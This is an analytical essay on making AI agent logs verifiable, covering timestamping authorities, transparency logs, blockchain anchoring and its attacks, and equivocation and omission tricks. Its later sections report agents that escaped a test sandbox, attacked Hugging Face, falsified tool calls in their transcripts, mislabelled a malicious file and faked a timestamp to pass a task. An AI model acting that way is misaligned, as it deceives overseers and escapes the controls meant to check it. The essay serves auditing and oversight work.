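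Shared ownership can be hard to spot. StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, looked separate from WoSign, which publicly described the two companies as independently managed. Mozilla established that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015, that WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's sole director, and that StartCom was probably using much of WoSign's certificate-issuing equipment. In July 2016 a researcher changed one parameter in a request to StartCom's automatic service and received two WoSign certificates, both dated December 2015. Because the same people controlled both companies, a date confirmed by both would not have had two independent sources.

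The multiplication also assumes that the TSAs are a random sample, but the vendor chooses them. If one TSA in a hundred will sell a false date and the vendor has 300 to choose from, it can expect to find three that will. The remedy is to name the TSAs in the contract before anything goes wrong, or to let the customer choose one, which gives more protection than having the vendor add two more.

### Logs that outsiders can check

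The log timestamps that exposed WoSign came from Certificate Transparency. Any authority can issue a certificate for any website, and the site's owner may never hear of it. To address this weakness, authorities submit certificates to public append-only logs. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, and major browsers now reject certificates that lack such timestamps. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but it is hard to hide one when website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

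The log's operator might still try to rewrite an old entry. A consistency proof lets an outsider check for that without rereading the log. Take the log of four records from the earlier example, with digests *a* to *d* and this root:

*r*4 = H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) )

After four more records, with digests *e* to *h*, the tree has a new root:

*r*8 = H( *r*4, *s* ), where *s* = H( H(*e*, *f*), H(*g*, *h*) )

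Someone who kept *r*4 asks the operator for *s* and checks that H(*r*4, *s*) equals *r*8. If the operator has changed, removed or reordered any of the first four records, no value of *s* will pass. For logs of other sizes the proof needs a few more digests.

Witnesses do this checking routinely. Each one stores the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new root, it sends each witness a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the root and the current time. Witnesses don't read the records, so they have little work to do. The verifier might require signatures from three of five named witnesses before accepting a root. To backdate the vendor's altered log to last month, the operator would then have to create a second version of the transparency log's past month and get three witnesses to sign it with false times.

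The same three-of-five rule gives less protection against an operator who plans two versions from the start. The operator could show one version to two witnesses and the other version to another two, and then need only the fifth to sign both. If the verifier requires four signatures out of five, any two sets of signers share at least three witnesses, all of whom would have to sign both versions.

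Certificate Transparency works because browser makers decide which logs count and website owners have a reason to read the entries. No equivalent body chooses logs or witnesses for AI vendors, and an outsider who reads a list of digests learns nothing about what the agents did. A transparency log of digests can still show when an AI log existed and whether its history has changed, but outsiders won't scrutinize it in the way that catches bad certificates.

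### SCITT, and what registration leaves open

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published as RFC 9943, generalises Certificate Transparency to any kind of signed statement. Emirdag's draft for agent logs builds on this architecture, which is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Unlike that draft, RFC 9943 has been through public review and has IETF consensus. Its examples are all from software supply chains, but the design doesn't depend on what the statements are about.

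In the 14:02 case, the vendor would sign a statement containing the digest of its log and send it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature against its list of accepted identities, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, so a verifier with the service's public key can check it offline. The vendor can register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

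Birkholz and colleagues require every service to keep an append-only log and to show everyone with access the same sequence of statements. The service can largely choose how to do this. Birkholz and colleagues mention trusted hardware, consensus protocols and cryptographic evidence, and they do not make witnesses compulsory. A customer whose vendor offers "a SCITT receipt" should ask who runs the service, who can read its log, and whether anyone outside checks it. The registration time is when the service added the statement, so without outside witnesses the customer is trusting the service's clock, as they would trust a timestamping authority's.

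The authors are frank about the limits of registration:

- It does not establish the order of events. Unless the service's policy promises otherwise, a verifier can't assume that statements appear in the order in which their issuers made them. The vendor could register the 14:03 deletion first and the 14:02 approval afterwards, or the other way round.
- It does not establish accuracy. Registration proves only that an issuer produced the statement, and issuers can make false statements by mistake or on purpose.
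- It does not establish completeness. An issuer can refuse to register some of its statements, or pick the ones that suit it.

A verifier can respond to selective registration by refusing any statement without a receipt, as Birkholz and colleagues advise. This would stop the vendor from later producing a convenient, unregistered log entry, but it would not reveal the warning at 14:01 that the vendor never registered.

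A transparency log also differs from a public ledger in that its operator can deliberately undo part of the record. If someone steals the service's signing key, RFC 9943 allows the operator to roll the log back to a point before the theft. Honest customers may then have receipts for entries that are no longer in the log.

### What it takes to rewrite a ledger

Small public ledgers have lost days of history, even though public ledgers are often called immutable. Ethereum Classic is a minor ledger that separated from Ethereum in 2016 and still relies on miners. Summerwill (2020), in *51% attack on ETC*, describes how, on 1 August 2020, a miner released more than 3,600 blocks that it had built in private over about 12 hours. Computers on the network follow whichever chain represents the most work, so most of them switched to the miner's chain. The transactions of those 12 hours disappeared from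 the main chain, and miners later put some of them into new blocks.

If the vendor had anchored its log there that day, the anchor might have vanished or reappeared with a later date. For a while, the result of checking the anchor would also have depended on the verifier's software, because OpenEthereum, a widely used program, could not process such a large change and stayed on the old chain.

Two more attacks followed within the month. The largest replaced over 7,000 blocks, about two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020). Waiting longer before relying on a transaction would not necessarily have helped. After the August 1 attack, Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, was waiting for 5,676 further blocks, which Summerwill thought was a good choice, but the largest attack replaced more blocks than that.

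The attackers seem to have been after money. Bitquery (2020), a blockchain data company, found that the miner in the first attack had used rented computing power, and later confirmed that some addresses had spent the same coins twice. But the same method could backdate a log. The attacker would have to rebuild every block from the false date onwards while the honest miners kept adding new ones. With *k* times the honest miners' power, rebuilding *T* hours of history takes *T*/(*k* − 1) hours. With twice their power, an attacker needs 12 hours to backdate a digest by 12 hours.

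An anchor on a little-used ledger can be weaker evidence than a token from a reputable TSA, because an attack on the ledger may be affordable. The Block quoted a rental price of $4,860 an hour for enough mining power to attack Ethereum Classic. If that was the price of matching the honest miners, renting twice that power for 12 hours would have cost about $117,000, less whatever the attacker earned from mining the blocks. A vendor facing a large claim might think that worthwhile. At the equivalent price for Ethereum, $474,600 an hour, the same attack would have cost about $11.4 million, assuming anyone could have rented that much power. Ethereum replaced mining with a different system in 2022, so its figure is out of date, but large ledgers are still more expensive to attack than small ones.

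Bitcoin also replaces blocks occasionally, usually because two miners find one at almost the same time. A longer replacement happened on 23 March 2026, when blocks from Foundry, a large group of miners, replaced two blocks found by two other groups. Logs in *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) show that most computers followed the losing chain for about five minutes, and one did so for about ten minutes longer. Some participants in the discussion suspected Foundry of deliberately holding back its blocks. Another estimated that two-block replacements happen perhaps once every three years. A vendor can guard against them by waiting for another six blocks, or about an hour, before saving the final proof.

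Secondary chains have a different weakness, because many rely on a single computer system, the sequencer, to order transactions. Base, whose test version Bindschaedler and colleagues used to measure costs, stopped producing blocks twice in two days in June 2026. The Block's *Base suffers second mainnet stall in two days* (2026) puts the first halt at about two hours. The second lasted less than 40 minutes. Neither halt would have damaged existing anchors, but if a vendor's agent had deleted a database at the start of the first one, the vendor would have had about two extra hours to edit the log before anchoring it, and could have blamed the outage for the delay.

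Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that users can bypass a failed sequencer by submitting a transaction directly to the secondary chain's contract on Ethereum. This costs more, and the vendor's software must support it. Requesting a token from a TSA during the halt is simpler.

Reading an old anchor may become harder even if the ledger survives. Anyone can run a full copy, but most lawyers and auditors will use a website that displays the ledger's contents, and they have to trust the company behind it. For example, Bitquery has stopped supporting Ethereum Classic, and in October 2026 it removed the links in its report on the 2020 attack because the website they pointed to no longer covers that ledger.

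### When the parties never agreed on anyone

Bindschaedler and colleagues make the best case for using a ledger anyway. They argue that any other method requires the two sides to have agreed in advance whose infrastructure to trust, whether that is the operator's signing key, a particular transparency log or a particular TSA. A ledger anchor needs no such agreement, since anyone with the record and its proof can check it. The anchor also remains if the operator goes out of business.

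They have in mind, for example, a dispute in which company A's agent hands a task to company B's, the task causes damage, and the companies disagree about what A authorised. Agents can do business with strangers at short notice, so the companies may not have had a chance to agree on a TSA. The authors accept that a TSA or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit.

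The argument is partly right but overstates the difference. A vendor can get a token from a timestamping authority (TSA) without asking anyone's permission, and anyone can check it later with the TSA's public certificate. The customer then has to decide whether to trust that TSA, just as a customer offered an anchor on Ethereum Classic would have to decide whether to trust that ledger. The advantage of Bitcoin or Ethereum is that the vendor can't choose a dishonest version of it, whereas it could look for a dishonest TSA among several hundred.

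The verifier still needs a source other than the ledger to learn which contract and account are the vendor's. How much this matters depends on the claim. Any transaction containing the right digest can show that the 14:02 entry existed by a certain time, whoever sent it. The verifier should take the time from the block itself, because a vendor can write a contract that reports any date. If one account anchors two roots for the same batch, Bindschaedler and colleagues count the earlier one. But to show that the vendor kept only one version of its log, the verifier must know every account the vendor used, and a list that the vendor supplies after the dispute begins is weak evidence. The two sides therefore need to have agreed on the account in advance.

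The anchor's survival is also less useful than it sounds, because an anchor is useless without the log. The paper acknowledges that the parties need a separate arrangement for keeping and disclosing the records. Whoever keeps those records could also keep a TSA's token, which takes up only a few kilobytes.

The paper's tests don't settle the question either. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, every version of the system could establish what had happened, but only the version with a ledger anchor counted as allowing neutral verification. The tests didn't compare that version with one using a TSA or transparency log.

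If the two sides already know each other, a simpler method still is for the vendor to email the day's Merkle root to the customer every evening. The customer then has a copy that the vendor can't alter, and knows when it arrived without relying on an outside party. If the customer's system returns a signed acknowledgement, the vendor also has evidence for a court. For the 14:02 dispute, this would do most of what a ledger does. It wouldn't help an insurer or an injured third party whom nobody had thought of when the agent was running, so a public anchor is better for them.

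### Legal weight

The law can also take the place of a prior agreement. Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a national supervisory body can grant a TSA "qualified" status and later withdraw it. Courts must presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the data has not changed since, according to the text on EUR-Lex. If the vendor had used a qualified TSA, the customer would have to prove the date wrong, despite having had no say in choosing the TSA. The WoSign investigation suggests how hard proving this could be. Supervisors also check what will happen to a qualified provider's information if the provider closes, which partly addresses the concern about how long a TSA will last.

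eIDAS now covers electronic ledgers as well, but the presumption for them is narrower. Courts must presume that the records in a qualified ledger are intact and in the right chronological order. The article doesn't mention the accuracy of the date and time. One or more qualified providers must also create and manage the ledger, which rules out Bitcoin and Ethereum because no such provider runs them.

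The European Commission's detailed rules, reproduced in *eIDAS - Qualified electronic ledgers* (2025), make such ledgers even less like an open blockchain. Users must sign or seal their records with qualified certificates, and the provider must publish how the ledger reaches agreement and how long users should wait before treating a record as final. Such a ledger would closely resemble a transparency log with a supervised operator.

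A court in the EU can't reject a Bitcoin anchor just because it is electronic or comes from a ledger without qualified status. But an operator relying on the anchor gets no presumption in its favour, and would probably need an expert to explain hashes, block times and proofs to the judge. An operator in the EU that wants to establish when a log existed should therefore get a qualified timestamp first, and treat a ledger anchor as an addition.

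Some courts and legislatures have accepted blockchain evidence. In a copyright case in June 2018, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China admitted a copy of a web page whose digest was on the Bitcoin ledger. The judges also considered whether the company that had captured the page was independent of the claimant, and how it had made the capture. In the US, a Vermont statute requires courts to presume that a record entered a blockchain at the date and time the blockchain shows, but the presumption does not extend to the truth of the record's contents.

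## Checking that the log is complete and that there is only one

A court that accepts the date on the vendor's log still has to decide whether the log is complete and whether the vendor has another one. A valid anchor doesn't help with either question. It links one digest to one time, and the vendor chooses what to hash and how many digests to publish.

### Records that the vendor leaves out

If the recorder never wrote down the warning at 14:01, the log still passes every check against its anchor.

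Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint on the operator's own records can show that the log is complete. Suppose the log shows two deletions in November, both approved by the customer, and the claim is that the customer approved every deletion that month. The agent may have made only those two, or it may also have made a third without approval, which the vendor left out. The log and its anchors are identical in either case, so any rule that relies on them gives the same verdict. Accepting the claim would be wrong if the third deletion happened, and rejecting it would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is that the claim is undecidable. This holds even though Zhao's model makes the verifier's task easier by assuming that the operator never invents an action.

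A customer can disprove the vendor's claim that every deletion was approved by showing one deletion that definitely happened and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. Supporting the claim is harder, because the vendor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved deletion.

Logs can also omit events without anyone meaning to hide them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls and usually write its log. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, or sends one with an argument it doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs of unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, and the resulting logs looked complete.

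Dai and colleagues also made another harness, aider, omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs. Aider's hash chain still passed verification every time. They then asked two AI models whether the records were faithful. The first rejected 7 of the 14 incomplete records but also 5 of 13 honest ones, and the second rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records but also 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither could tell the difference. A more skilled reader might do little better, because an omission may leave no trace in the text.

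Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their Flight Recorder. Its chained roots expose a missing batch, but if the operator suppresses an event before anchoring the batch it belongs to, nobody can detect the omission from the log alone.

### Late anchors and withheld logs

A vendor that wants more time to edit its log can anchor it late and blame a slow network. An anchor from 17:00 is as valid as one from 14:20, but it leaves almost three hours in which the vendor could have changed an entry made at 14:02. The customer can object only if the vendor promised to anchor by a certain time.

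The vendor can also anchor an accurate log on time and later refuse to hand it over, or claim that a disk failed. If the vendor used the Flight Recorder with encryption, the customer would need the decryption keys as well as the log, so any disclosure agreement has to cover both.

Partial withholding is harder to spot. Inclusion proofs let the vendor disclose the 14:02 entry and keep the other 999 records in the batch private. That protects other people's data, but it also lets the vendor withhold a warning it recorded at 14:01. The contract should therefore specify which records the vendor must produce after an incident, such as all those from the preceding hour.

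It should also say what happens if the vendor can't produce them. Zhao would report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, but not as proof that the agent broke the rules, because the missing approval may have existed. The parties could agree on something stricter, such as making the vendor pay when its log is missing.

### 1,024 logs for $2.35

At 14:20 on the day of the deletion, the vendor knows that a dispute is coming but doesn't know what evidence the customer has. If the vendor anchors a single false log, a screenshot from the customer might contradict it. The vendor can avoid this risk by anchoring every version of the log it might need.

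Suppose the dispute will depend on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the engineer approved the deletion, whether the agent displayed a warning, and whether a backup existed. These facts have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and the vendor's software writes one log for each. At the speed *AuditWeave* reports for hash-chained logging, writing 1,024 versions of a 1,000-record log would take about 23 seconds.

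Bindschaedler and colleagues project a price of $2.295 per thousand anchors on a secondary chain, so anchoring all 1,024 logs separately would cost about $2.35. The vendor could cut this to the price of one anchor, about a quarter of a cent, by putting the digests of all the logs in a Merkle tree and anchoring only the root.

Months later, the customer produces a screenshot of the warning but has no record of whether the engineer approved the deletion. The vendor discloses the version of the log in which the agent displayed the warning and the engineer approved the deletion anyway. This version looks especially reliable because it matches the screenshot and its digest had been on the ledger since that afternoon, months before the vendor saw the screenshot.

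If the vendor used a single root, it also supplies an inclusion proof of ten digests. The customer can't tell that these come from 1,023 other versions of the same log, since digests of unrelated files would look the same. The vendor could say they belong to other clients and are confidential. With a shared service such as OpenTimestamps, most of the digests in a proof do come from unrelated users.

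A TSA has the same weakness. The vendor can ask for 1,024 tokens, or for one token on the Merkle root, and the TSA cannot tell what the digest represents. Using three TSAs doesn't help, because the vendor can send the same root to all of them. If the TSA is qualified under EU law, the court would presume the date is correct for whichever version the vendor discloses.

The trick works only for facts whose possible values the vendor can list in advance, and each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of logs. If the agent keeps running, the vendor also has to continue all 1,024 hash chains. The vendor can do this with software, or avoid it by ending the session after the incident.

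Verifiers can catch some equivocation by comparing the digests the vendor gave each of them, a practice researchers call gossip. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) observed that most proposed transparency systems relied on gossip, but that the few existing protocols weren't suited to near-term deployment. In a small dispute, the customer and the insurer can email each other their digests. This would catch a vendor that gave them different logs, but not one that prepared 1,024 logs and showed everyone the same one.

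### One agreed place for the anchors

A ledger helps verifiers check that there is only one log if they all know in advance the one place where its anchors must appear. For example, the vendor might name an Ethereum contract and account in its agreement with the customer. If the vendor then anchors two roots for the same batch there, anyone can see both, and Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. The customer can reject any log that the vendor anchored elsewhere.

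Tomescu and Devadas (2017), in *Catena*, use Bitcoin's own accounting to enforce a single sequence of entries. A Bitcoin transaction creates outputs, which are sums of money that a later transaction can spend. Miners ensure that nobody spends the same output twice. Catena uses this rule as follows:

1. The operator starts a log with a genesis transaction, which identifies the log and has an output for the next transaction to spend.
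2. To add an entry, the operator spends that output in a transaction with two outputs of its own. One contains the entry and is unspendable. The other returns the remaining money to the operator.
3. The next entry has to spend the returned money. Only one transaction can do this, so only one entry can come next.

The operator could create two versions of the fifth entry only by spending the fourth entry's output twice, which would require rewriting Bitcoin's history. A verifier who has followed the chain from the genesis transaction therefore knows that no second version exists, without searching the rest of the ledger. In November 2016, this meant the verifier had to download about 35 megabytes, plus 600 bytes per entry, instead of almost 90 gigabytes. The operator paid about 12 cents for each entry and could add one roughly every ten minutes.

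An operator can show different versions of a Catena log to verifiers who don't check that each transaction spends the previous one. A vendor could also start 1,024 separate logs unless the contract identifies one genesis transaction. If verifiers rely on the operator to send them entries, it can hide the newest ones.

A single Catena entry could also be a Merkle root over 1,024 logs, so the parties have to agree on the anchor's format as well as its location. Each anchor should commit to one batch, state the number of records, and position each record by its sequence number. Record 41 in a batch of 1,000 then has a proof of exactly ten digests in a fixed left-and-right order, and only one record can match the root at that position. If the vendor combined many versions under one root, the proof would have the wrong length or lead to the wrong position.

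In a 2018 lecture, Tomescu and Devadas illustrated non-equivocation with the words "Might be false, but everybody sees it." With a private AI log, the public sees only the digest. People can use it to confirm that there is one official log, but they can't tell whether the vendor left anything out.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well anchoring detects a fork, a second log that shares its early records with the original and then diverges. They recorded and anchored the original, made the fork with a separate recorder, and compared the fork's roots with those on the ledger. They detected all ten forks they tested, each with a different point of divergence. With only a hash chain and a Merkle tree, they detected none, because each version was internally consistent.

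This result holds only if the original was the first version on the ledger. If the vendor anchors a false log at 14:20 and never anchors the true one, the false log matches the ledger and the true one looks like the fork. A customer who held a TSA's token for the original could also have detected the forks in the test.

An agreed place for anchors provides a list of them, which TSA tokens alone do not, because a TSA has no duty to publish the tokens each client has requested. That place can be a blockchain, but it can also be a transparency log with outside witnesses or a daily email to the customer, provided the same format rules apply.

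### What each check misses

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchoring schedule | Late or skipped anchors | Anything the vendor removes before the next anchor is due |
| Sequence numbers, with a count in each anchor | Gaps where the vendor deleted numbered records | Events that never got a number, and deletions that the vendor hid by renumbering before it anchored |
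| Copies held by others | Records that the vendor later removes, changes or withholds | Anything already missing from the copy |
| Independent list of expected events | Events on the list that are not in the log | Events that are in neither |
| Someone who watches the anchors | Missed deadlines and conflicting anchors | Omissions from a log that the watcher can't read |

A schedule should require an anchor even when the agent has done nothing, so that the vendor can't explain a missing anchor by claiming the agent was inactive. A verifier can't use Bitcoin block times to check a ten-minute schedule, because those times may be wrong by an hour or two. A watcher who records when each anchor appears can check the schedule more precisely.

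Sequence numbers are more useful if the vendor's logging software doesn't assign them. Brömme proposes a separate audit gateway that numbers events and links them together, but the gateway can't number an action that bypasses it.

Copies help only if the people who hold them check the log against them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach describe auditors who check an untrusted logger by challenging it to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier state. The customer could challenge the logger about an approval its engineer had submitted, but it wouldn't know to ask about the 14:01 warning. A copy of the digest is enough to detect changes, but protecting against withholding requires a copy of the full log.

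### Comparison with an independent list

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of how an independent list works. A firm's AI agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and contains three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The discrepancy shows that something is wrong, but the cause is unclear. The agent may have bypassed its own logging, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email from the agent's account. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email.

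In the 14:02 dispute, the cloud provider's record of incoming requests could serve the same purpose as the gateway. It should include every deletion the agent requested, but not a warning that never left the vendor's system.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on real agent runs. They kept a second record, outside the harness, of its messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Software then looked for items in the second record that were missing from the harness's own. To test the software, the researchers removed single items from copies of the harness's records. It found 43 of 44 omissions in one set of runs and 29 of 30 in another, for which they had fixed the rules beforehand. On the 84 unaltered records in the second set, it reported only tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

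The second record was also incomplete. The output of an agent's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the record of messages didn't contain it. The other part of the record showed only the exit code, a number that usually indicates whether a program succeeded.

The method also assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest, so the vendor couldn't keep it in the 14:02 dispute. The model provider is one alternative. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the second set, and every copy matched their own record exactly. Such copies help only if the provider keeps them and will release them to the customer.

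### Somebody has to watch

A public record can go unread for a long time, even by the company it concerns. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet service run by Cloudflare. The certificates were in public transparency logs, which Cloudflare uses for the alerts it offers its customers. But Cloudflare began investigating only in September 2025, after outsiders had reported the certificates. Its staff had mishandled the first two reports sent to its disclosure programme.

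Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company missed the certificates. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it didn't filter alerts adequately, and it had left them off for some of its own domains because there were too many alerts to review. The alerts now cover more than 650,000 customer domains, but Yang and Nakarikanti acknowledge in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that customers also received too many unhelpful alerts, because Cloudflare itself issues so many certificates for them.

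A person who watches a vendor's anchors can report a missed deadline or a second root for the same batch. Cloudflare could recognise a certificate it hadn't requested, but the watcher has no similar way to recognise an incomplete log. Brömme suggests software that regularly checks the records against their anchors and against an independent list of expected events, then anchors its own reports. The vendor shouldn't run this software.

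Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having operators deposit money on the ledger, which anyone who proved fraud could claim. This might work for conflicting anchors, which anyone can see. It would do little about a missing 14:01 warning, because a claimant would need evidence from outside the log to prove that the warning existed.

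## Checking that the record was true when it was written

A log can be false even if it is complete, exists in only one version and has an undisputed date. If the engineer refused the deletion at 14:02 but the vendor's recorder wrote "approved", the log would still pass every check described so far. The anchor would only make the record harder to correct later.

### What a ledger can check

A public ledger runs on computers called nodes, which check each transaction before they accept it. For a payment, a node checks the sender's signature, then looks in its own copy of the ledger to see whether the sender has enough money. The ledger's rules define a valid signature and a sufficient balance, so all nodes that apply those rules to the same data get the same answer.

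When the vendor anchors its log, the nodes check that the vendor's account signed the transaction and can pay the fee. They treat the digest as 32 arbitrary bytes. Even if the vendor published the whole log, the nodes couldn't check whether an engineer recorded as approving a deletion had really approved it.

An oracle is a person or service that reports outside facts to a ledger. Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, wrote in 2011 that Bitcoin needed oracles because its nodes couldn't measure arbitrary conditions. Caldarelli (2025) recounts in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that early developers were sceptical and that some saw the idea as "cheating", because it brings back a party everyone has to trust.

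Caldarelli traces bad oracle data to technical failures, such as bugs and tampering, and to the interests of whoever runs the oracle. The vendor's recorder may likewise misreport the 14:02 approval because of a bug, or because the vendor will have to pay if the engineer actually refused.

### Why more reporters don't help

The main response to the oracle problem is to use many oracles instead of one. Suppose a smart contract needs the price of ether and gets it from seven oracles. Five report prices between $2,498 and $2,503, and two whose operators have taken bribes report $9,000. The contract uses the median, which is still one of the honest prices. An attacker would have to corrupt four of the seven to control the result.

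This works fairly well because the price is public. Each reporter can look it up on several exchanges, and anyone can check the answers afterwards. But reporters can collude, and if they are anonymous, one person can pose as several. Caldarelli notes that Orisi, an early Bitcoin project with multiple reporters, had both problems.

Later designs reward honest reporters or give them reputations to protect. But people can sell or steal the tokens that represent a reputation, and Truthcoin, an incentive-based design from 2014, was still in development when Caldarelli wrote. Another technique averages prices over time so that a brief spike has little effect. Caldarelli notes that this doesn't establish the truth either, because it may replace a correct but unusual price with a wrong average.

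Suppose the seven reporters must report whether the engineer approved the deletion. None of them was there, so each queries the vendor's server, which returns "approved". The contract receives seven matching reports, but they all come from one source. If seven independent reporters were each wrong 1 per cent of the time, a majority would be wrong about once in three million cases. If all seven copy a server that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 1 per cent of the time. Fining anyone who disagrees with the majority would make the problem worse by punishing a reporter who doubted the server.

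A signature on a record doesn't show that the record is true. Oraclize, an early oracle service, attached cryptographic proof that its data came unaltered from a particular source, but Caldarelli observes that this can't prove the source told the truth. Caldarelli also gives the example of academic records that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signs and puts on the Bitcoin ledger. The signature shows that a record came from MIT, and people believe the contents because a well-known university is very unlikely to issue a fake. The vendor's signature on the 14:02 entry would likewise identify the vendor, but the vendor has a reason to invent an approval.

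A signed report from someone who saw the event and has no stake in the dispute would be better. Some oracle systems let the original source publish its data directly. For instance, the cloud provider in the 14:02 dispute could sign its own record of the deletion request. But nobody can force it to take part, and it never saw the engineer's approval.

### Four records of one action

A log entry about an agent's action may record any of four things, and operators often don't say which:

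| What the log contains | Example from 14:03 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | "I removed an unused test volume" | Whether the model did this, or anything at all |
| The command requested | A request to delete volume 7 | Whether any program ran it |
| The command executed | The deletion ran and the program reported success | What was on volume 7, and whether it has really gone |
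| The resulting change | Volume 7 no longer exists | Who or what deleted it, and on whose authority |

The model's own account is the least reliable. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report by METR and Redwood Research staff, describes an agent that submitted a malicious configuration file while taking part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agent's note called the file a metadata test and a format validation.

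A model can also make things up for no apparent reason. The investigators used AI agents to analyse their evidence, and one reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. If a recorder had stored either agent's statement as fact, the statement would have been false from the start, but its digest would still have been valid.

A log of a model's requests may include commands that never ran. In the SWE-agent tests by Dai and colleagues, for example, the harness rejected some of the model's tool calls, and such a log would still have included them.

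A command can also run as recorded and have an unexpected effect. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how agents put their own software into the company's internal package store under the name of a trusted package. An accurate log of a later command to run the trusted package would not have shown the substitution. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the substitute.

Even the date in a record can be false at the source. OpenAI also describes an agent in training whose task required a social media post to show an update time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no setting for this, so the agent gained control of the system and changed the time. A recorder that copied the post's date would have logged April 2025, whatever the real date, and an anchor from 2026 would be consistent with that entry.

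Operators can reveal some of these discrepancies by recording the stages separately. In a hypothetical example of agents repairing a cloud system, Brömme anchors the human approval, the details of the executed command and the resulting state as separate items. A verifier could then notice if the engineer approved one deletion and the agent carried out another. The comparison is much weaker if one compromised recorder supplies all three items.

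### False entries in the OpenAI transcripts

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way. Some found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly in search of information about how the test was scored.

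OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls. At least 96 contained falsified tool calls, which the investigators judged to be small-scale tests. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. The true number is probably higher than 96, because their automated search missed several cases they found in other ways.

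The agents had a motive that could also arise in ordinary audits. They had already worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts. An agent may try to falsify its log if it expects someone to judge it, even if nobody will.

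Many agents also wanted to change what was already in their transcripts. Some edited log files they could reach, but this had no effect because a separate mechanism produced the transcripts the investigators read. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had changed an earlier entry in those transcripts. All the falsification they confirmed therefore happened when the record was written, before an anchor could have protected it. They add that agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after the period under investigation ended on 13 July, and might have altered entries then.

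### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August 2026, and Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen it beforehand. OpenAI acknowledges that the models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues report that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts OpenAI had given them.

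*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats OpenAI's statement as proved false. That goes too far, because OpenAI may mean different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, and neither report settles whether it does. If the logs are different, comparing them could reveal where the agents had falsified their tool calls. If they are the same, the two reports contradict each other.

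The commentary also argues that neither report can prove that the transcripts are complete, unchanged and true to the commands that ran. This is right, but anchoring would have directly shown only whether the transcripts were changed later.

The accounts also disagree on smaller points. Wijk and colleagues say an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July. OpenAI's technical report gives almost exactly the same time but a count of 14, as does its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An anchored copy of the agent's message could have shown what the agent posted, but someone would still have had to test the credentials to know how many worked.

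The reports also date the agents' message board differently. OpenAI puts the first confirmed entry at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say an agent set up the main board at about 23:00. By their account, the agent wrote its first message seven hours after discovering that it could create entries. OpenAI may have counted a test entry that Wijk and colleagues left out. If so, both times could be correct, and more precise timestamps would not remove the disagreement.

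### What an anchor would have settled

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly.

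The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. Errors elsewhere may be larger, because known times tend to cluster, so the test favoured the easier stretches. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates were within a few minutes of them.

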